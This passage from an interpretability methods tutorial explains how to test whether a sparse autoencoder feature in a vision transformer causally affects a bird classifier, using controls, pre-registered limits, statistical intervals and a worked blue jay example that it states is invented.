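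The obvious check is to run the edit separately on all patches, on the high-norm patches only, and on the rest. The experimenter has to decide which patches count as high-norm. Ro and colleagues use a fixed norm of 60 for a base-sized CLIP model and 100 for larger ones. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% in each model. This cutoff is easier to apply across architectures, but it labels about 4 of every 196 patches as outliers on average, even in a model with no unusual tokens.

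Another useful test is to shift the image. Ro and colleagues cropped the same image twice, one patch apart, and compared the CLS token's attention over the area the crops share. In the base-sized CLIP model, the pattern of attention over high-norm tokens moved by about 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for ordinary tokens. They apply the same test to individual SAE features. A feature whose activation moves around between the two crops probably carries global information, even if its label describes something local, such as fur. If an edit's effect changes a lot after a one-patch shift, high-norm patches are a likely reason.

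*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that create these high-norm tokens, and used those neurons to move the high norms onto chosen patches. Moving them onto written text hid this local information and improved robustness to typographic attacks by 43%. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) investigates feedback from the CLS token into the patches as a possible cause of the high-norm tokens.

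SAE features on high-norm patches may not matter much to the output. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that removing the five most active SAE features in DINOv2's high-norm tokens had an effect of 0.31%, nearly the same as removing the five least active (0.28%). Features from register tokens were about 150 times as important. The comparison with register tokens used one SAE on the standard model and another on a version with registers, so differences between the models or the SAEs could explain some of the gap. The result is still a reason to measure the influence of high-norm patches rather than assume it.

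The same code can therefore test different things in the two versions of DINOv2. In the standard version, an all-patch edit includes the high-norm tokens. In the version with registers, much of the global information is in the registers, so an edit that skips the registers does not edit that information.

### Entangled concepts

Waterbirds usually appear near water, so an SAE may learn a feature that represents both. Suppose the "water" feature has the decoder direction

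$$d = 0.8\,u_{\text{water}} + 0.6\,u_{\text{waterbird}}$$

where the two $u$ vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If the feature's value is 5, zero ablation removes 4 units of "water" and 3 units of "waterbird". A classifier that ignores the background completely and adds one point per unit of "waterbird" would still lose 3 points. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that it relies on water. A random direction of the same length would have much less effect, so the usual controls wouldn't reveal the mistake.

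A good first check is to compare the feature's values across the four groups in the Waterbirds dataset. A clean "water" feature should have similar values for both kinds of bird on water and be close to zero on land. If it also fires for waterbirds on land, it partly detects the bird. But this check tests only the encoder, which could respond to water alone while the decoder direction still includes some "waterbird", as in the example.

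The existing ViT results suggest that entanglement isn't always severe. When Joseph and colleagues removed background features from CLIP, overall accuracy on Waterbirds rose slightly. Overall accuracy should have fallen if those features had carried much of the information about the birds, although it could still have fallen within one group.

Bal found a possible sign of entanglement in GPT-2, where a handful of decoder directions were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. But only 7 of the 83 concepts had a match good enough to count as recovered, so the repeated directions may be the nearest available ones for concepts the SAE never learned.

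### Comparing the feature edit with an edited image

The entangled "water" feature would be easy to expose by changing the water itself. Waterbirds is convenient for this because its pictures are composites, so an experimenter can put the same bird in the same position on land. Let $I$ be the original picture, $I'$ the changed one, and $m$ the output of interest, such as the margin for "waterbird". The effect of the image change is

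$$T = m(I') - m(I)$$

Replacing *every* token's activation vector at one layer with its counterpart from $I'$ also changes the output by exactly $T$, because the later layers receive nothing else. The experimenter can then transfer only the feature. Let $\Delta$ be the full difference between the two sets of vectors, and split it into the part due to feature $j$ and the rest:

$$\Delta = \left(f_j(I') - f_j(I)\right) d_j + \Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

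For small changes, the effects of the two parts add up to $T$. If the feature accounts for most of $T$, it carries most of what the model uses from this image change. If its effect is much smaller than $T$, other features or the reconstruction error carry the rest. In the entangled feature example, transferring the feature lowers the logit by 3, but changing the background has no effect because the bird is still there. The rest of the difference must therefore raise the logit by 3.

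In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made the equivalent comparison in language models, using pairs of sentences. They trained single directions in the last state before the output to produce the answer expected for the other sentence. On film reviews, these directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the whole sentence, across six small models. Much of the excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects, and most of it disappeared when they trained the directions to match $T$ instead.

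An SAE's training doesn't reward large effects on the output, so its features are less likely to overshoot. A result above $T$ can still be correct, since later layers could push the output the other way. But it means the feature edit overstates the visible change's effect on the model.

The second picture has to match the first closely. Kousar and Zia replaced a MambaVision block's output with either its output on an unrelated image or its mean output. Using the unrelated image did significantly more damage in 7 of 12 blocks and significantly less in none. They point out that the outputs for two unrelated images differ about 1.4 times as much as one image's output differs from the mean, so using real activations doesn't make the edit small.

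Image edits also have side effects. Pasting a bird onto a new background can leave visible edges, and recolouring feathers can remove their texture. Pasting the bird onto a *different* stretch of water shows how much of $T$ comes from the pasting. Typographic attacks are easier to work with because the photographs with and without the added word are already a matched pair.

Two edits can lower the "blue jay" logit equally for different reasons, so it helps to compare their effects across all classes. If recolouring the feathers raises the logit for Clark's nutcracker, but editing the feature raises the logit for the indigo bunting, which is bright blue, the feature probably represents something other than blue feathers.

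## A complete test worked through with numbers

This example tests whether one SAE feature represents blue plumage and whether a bird classifier uses it to recognise blue jays. The test uses the CLIP model, SAE and bird classifier from the blue jay experiment by Stevens and colleagues, but on many photographs instead of one. The photographs and results are invented, but any numbers attributed to a named study are real.

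### Committing to a prediction

Before running any test photograph, the experimenter writes down the plan:

| Decision | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Edit | Set the feature to zero on every patch token at layer 11 and keep the reconstruction error |
| Strength | Remove 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the feature's value on each patch; the last is the main test |
| What the feature carries | Recolouring the plumage grey lowers the feature's total value by at least half |
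| Predicted rival | At least half of the changed labels become Clark's nutcracker |
| Controls | 100 random features that fire about as often and as strongly, and on as many patches of a blue jay |
| Side effects on other birds | Among 20 species without blue plumage, at most 2% of labels change overall and at most 10% in any one species |
| Side effects on blue jays | The margin between field sparrow and song sparrow moves by at most 0.3 on average |
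| The claim succeeds if | The whole 95% interval for changed labels is above 30%, and at most 4 controls do as well |
| The claim fails if | Fewer than 10% of labels change, or 5 or more controls do as well |

Any other result would count as a small contribution.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) also named the possible outcomes in advance, for features of the language model GPT-2 that respond to people's names. They could be necessary for the right answer, contribute to it, or merely correlate with it. Removing one feature lowered the score for its name by about 0.7 logits, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen were removed together, so Munigety classed them as contributing. Those three outcomes cover almost any result, so the hypothesis could hardly have failed without numerical limits.

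The experimenter should also date the plan and list every later change, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does for a test of language-model features. The researchers committed to their plan before the first run with matched controls, and promised to withdraw the claim if the interval for the main difference included zero. In that run, ablation supported the proposed meaning of 46% of the features and 7% of the controls. They then made seven changes, including a stricter data split and closer matching, and got 45% and 0.5%. Both runs point the same way, but the first is the cleaner test because the researchers made the changes after seeing a result.

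### Separate photographs for choosing and testing

The experimenter has 115 photographs of blue jays that were not used to train the head. The experimenter uses 40 of them, along with 40 photographs of grey birds, to choose the feature. This involves ranking features by the difference in their average values between the two groups and taking the highest-ranked one whose top images show blue plumage. The other 75 blue jay photographs are for testing. The unedited model labels 60 of these correctly, and, as planned, the test uses only those 60.

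If the same photographs were used to choose a feature and to test it, a coincidence in them could make the feature look both meaningful and effective. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* found features from their 50 strongest test patches and ablated them on those same patches, so its results apply to images on which the features are unusually strong. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), which studies a language model, uses a safer procedure. It selects features on a training split, then fixes the set of features, their thresholds and their addition strengths before the evaluation.

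All of a photographer's pictures should go on the same side of the split, because one photographer may have taken ten pictures of the same bird and a random split could separate them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found a problem of this kind in text by splitting it into blocks containing different articles. Of the paper's 600 selected features, 118 were associated with the same word fragment, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the test articles. A random split would probably have put that article on both sides and hidden the problem.

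### The main result

Half of the claim is about what information the feature carries. Han and colleagues showed that the patches where a feature fires needn't contain the evidence that activates it, so the experimenter tests this half by changing the picture. It passes because recolouring the plumage grey lowers the feature's total value by 85% on average, while recolouring an equal area of background lowers it by 6%.

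Ablation changes the label of 36 of the 60 photographs, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions, is about 47% to 71%, which is entirely above the 30% limit.

The formula assumes the experimenter fixed the number of photographs in advance. Checking the rate after every few photographs and stopping when it looks good would make the interval too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. The simplest would run from 28% to 92% here. More refined versions are much narrower, but with only 60 photographs, it is easier to run all the photographs before checking the rate.

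The photograph is the unit of analysis because the classifier gives one label per photograph. Suppose the feature is active on 25 patches in each photograph. Counting these 1,500 patches as separate trials would shrink the interval to about 57.5% to 62.5%, even though the experiment would contain no more photographs. The language-model study made the equivalent correction when it switched to calculating standard errors over text sequences instead of individual tokens.

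The experimenter then ablates each of the 100 control features on the same 60 photographs. On average a control changes 3 labels, and the most effective one changes 11. None does as well as the tested feature, so the p-value formula for random controls gives

$$p = \frac{0 + 1}{100 + 1} = \frac{1}{101} \approx 0.0099$$

If the tested feature were another matched feature, it would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it would come first in one test out of 101 on average. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why 1 must be added to the number of controls that rank at least as high as the tested feature. Without it, the p-value here would be zero, which no finite number of controls can justify.

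Using the same photographs for every feature makes the comparison paired. Some photographs are so close to the boundary between two species that almost any edit changes their label, and a separate set for the controls might contain more or fewer of these. Suppose a control changes 3 labels, and 2 of them also change when the experimenter ablates the tested feature. Then 34 labels change only with the tested feature, 1 changes only with the control, and the other 25 don't distinguish the two edits. Asiaee also notes that paired differences often vary much less than two separate estimates, so the same number of photographs gives a more precise comparison.

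Testing more photographs can't make up for having too few controls. Zhang and colleagues compared a selected group of language-model features with one random group, at equal output change. The selected group had the larger effect on 24 of 25 inputs, but the researchers drew no conclusion about random groups in general because they had tested only one.

### Why screening needs a separate confirmation

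A p-value of 1/101 is good evidence about one feature chosen in advance, but it would be very weak evidence if the experimenter had tested all 24,576 features in the dictionary and reported the best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain locations that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of locations tested.

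The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{24{,}576} \approx 0.000002$$

With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is nearly 5,000 times the corrected significance level. Reaching that level would take 491,519 controls, about 20 times the number of features in the dictionary. Random directions could supply enough controls, but testing each feature on 60 photographs would then take more than 29 million runs of the edited model.

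Omitting the 1 from the formula would be much worse. Even if no feature were special, about 243 of the 24,576 would beat all 100 of their controls by luck. Each would get a p-value of zero and survive any correction. Phipson and Smyth give the same warning for genetics. In their example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each would produce about 30 such false results.

The experimenter can avoid this problem by using screening only to find candidates, then confirming a few of them on new photographs. With five candidates, the corrected significance level is 0.01, which 100 controls can just meet because their smallest possible p-value is 1/101. With six, the level is 0.0083, and the experimenter needs at least 119 controls.

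*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) screens features less strictly. It compares them with knockoffs, synthetic copies that imitate how the features vary together but carry no extra information about the label. This limits the expected share of false discoveries, and the study reports 129 discoveries at a 10% limit. The limit holds on average, so a particular list can contain more than 10% false discoveries. The method tests only for association with labels, so the listed features still need ablation to test whether they affect the model's output.

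Testing on new photographs doesn't solve every selection problem, because some features affect the output more than others. If the experimenter had searched the dictionary for the feature with the largest ablation effect, that feature would almost certainly beat 100 random features on new photographs too, so p = 1/101 would add little. Its flip rate on the new photographs would still be a fair estimate. In the invented test, the ranking is more informative because the experimenter chose the feature by when it fires and by its top images, without looking at its effect on the label.

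### The rival, side effects and strength

Of the 36 changed labels, 22 (61%) became Clark's nutcracker, which meets the prediction. But the nutcracker was already in second place in 17 of those 22 photographs, so it would have become the top label once the blue jay's score fell far enough. It overtook another species in only the other 5. As in the published photograph, most of the nutcracker's gain therefore comes from the drop in the blue jay's score.

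For the 20 species without blue plumage, the experimenter has 600 photographs that the model labels correctly, 30 per species. Ablation changes 9 of these labels (1.5%), within the overall limit of 2%. However, 4 of the 9 are belted kingfishers, which is 13% of that species' photographs and over the limit of 10%. The interval for the kingfisher rate is about 5% to 30%, so the true rate may be within the limit. The experimenter should still report the breach. Because kingfishers are blue-grey, the experimenter should also test "blue or blue-grey plumage" as a new hypothesis on new photographs, rather than move kingfishers to the blue group after seeing the result.

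The overall rate is low partly because the feature is mostly inactive on these birds. The blue jay photographs are a harder test because the edit is active on all of them. On these, the margin between field sparrow and song sparrow moves by 0.1 on average, within the limit of 0.3.

The strength curve gives the effect at each level set in the plan:

| Share of the feature removed | Labels changed, of 60 | Mean margin of blue jay over its closest rival |
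|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 25 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 36 | −0.3 |

The margin falls by 0.5 or 0.6 at every step. The effect therefore doesn't depend on removing the feature completely.

### Adding the feature to a grey bird

The plan also includes a secondary test, which can't change the verdict on the main claim. The experimenter takes 40 unused photographs of Clark's nutcracker and adds the feature to the patches showing the bird, at its median value on blue jay plumage. The experimenter predicts that the label will change to "blue jay". It changes to "blue jay" in only 1 of the 40 photographs, or 2.5%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 13%.

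The edit might have been too weak to change any label. To check this, the experimenter pushes the same patches equally far along the difference of means between blue jays and nutcrackers. This changes 29 of the 40 labels to blue jay, so an edit of this size in this place can evidently change the label. A positive control like this can also fail. In two of the four language-model settings in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablating a direction that should have affected the chosen word often harmed other predictions more, so the researchers couldn't use it to check their test.

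The margins are more informative than the labels here. Adding the blue-plumage feature to nutcracker images reduces the nutcracker's average lead over the blue jay from 4.0 to 3.1, a change of 0.9 in the predicted direction. Removing it from blue jay images reduces their margin by 2.1. Even a change of 2.1 would have left the average nutcracker ahead, so the unchanged labels don't contradict the ablation result. Adding this much of the feature isn't enough to change the label from nutcracker to blue jay.

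The classifier may also need to detect a crest and a black necklace before blue plumage has its full effect. To test this, the experimenter could recolour the birds grey in new images of blue jays, leaving the crest and necklace in place, and then add the feature. If the label changes to "blue jay" much more often than it did for nutcrackers, that would support the explanation, although the difference could also arise because the recoloured jays start closer to the decision boundary.

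Real tests also produce mixed results like this one. In the same language-model study, ablation supported 183 of 405 features, and adding the feature where it was normally inactive supported 162 of those 183. The other 21 resemble the invented feature in that only ablation supported them. Another 100 features were supported only by addition. However, the researchers ran no matched controls for addition, so some of those 100 might reflect the general effect of perturbing the activations.

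Under the limits set in advance, the results support the claim that the classifier uses this feature to recognise blue jays. Because of the kingfishers, they do not support the claim that the feature's effects are confined to blue plumage. Both conclusions apply to photographs like the ones tested. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still fired reliably, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. Photographs from a garden camera would need their own test, even if the feature clearly fires on them.

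### What to report

Excluding cases can change the reported rate. The 60% flip rate leaves out the 15 blue jay images that the model mislabelled before the edit. Counting them as unchanged would lower the rate to 36 of 75, or 48%. In the language-model study, the success rate would have fallen from 45% to 31% if features too rare to test had been counted as unsupported.

Asiaee recommends stating which inputs and interventions a result covers, giving an interval, and disclosing any selection among components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the null comparisons, the uncertainty and the scope of the claim. For a feature edit in a ViT, this comes to the following:

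| Part of the report | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights of the ViT and the task head, and accuracy before the edit |
| SAE | The trained file, its layer, token types and input scaling, and the variance it explains |
| Feature | Its index, its top images, the selection rule, and how many features the search covered |
| Plan | Its date, all predictions and limits, and each later change, with whether the result was already known |
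| Images | Sources, the rule for splitting them, all exclusions, and the result with excluded images counted |
| Edit | The formula, the strength, the tokens edited, and whether the reconstruction error was kept |
| Main result | Counts, an interval over images, and the change in margin for every image |
| Controls | How many, how they were matched, the effect of each one, and the p-value formula |
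| Side effects | Every limit next to its result, and the worst-affected class |
| Strength | The full curve, marked with the feature's range on real images |
| Other tests | Every test run, including additions that changed nothing and their positive controls |
| Scope | The kinds of image, models and SAE training seeds that the test covered |
| Materials | Code, image lists and random seeds |
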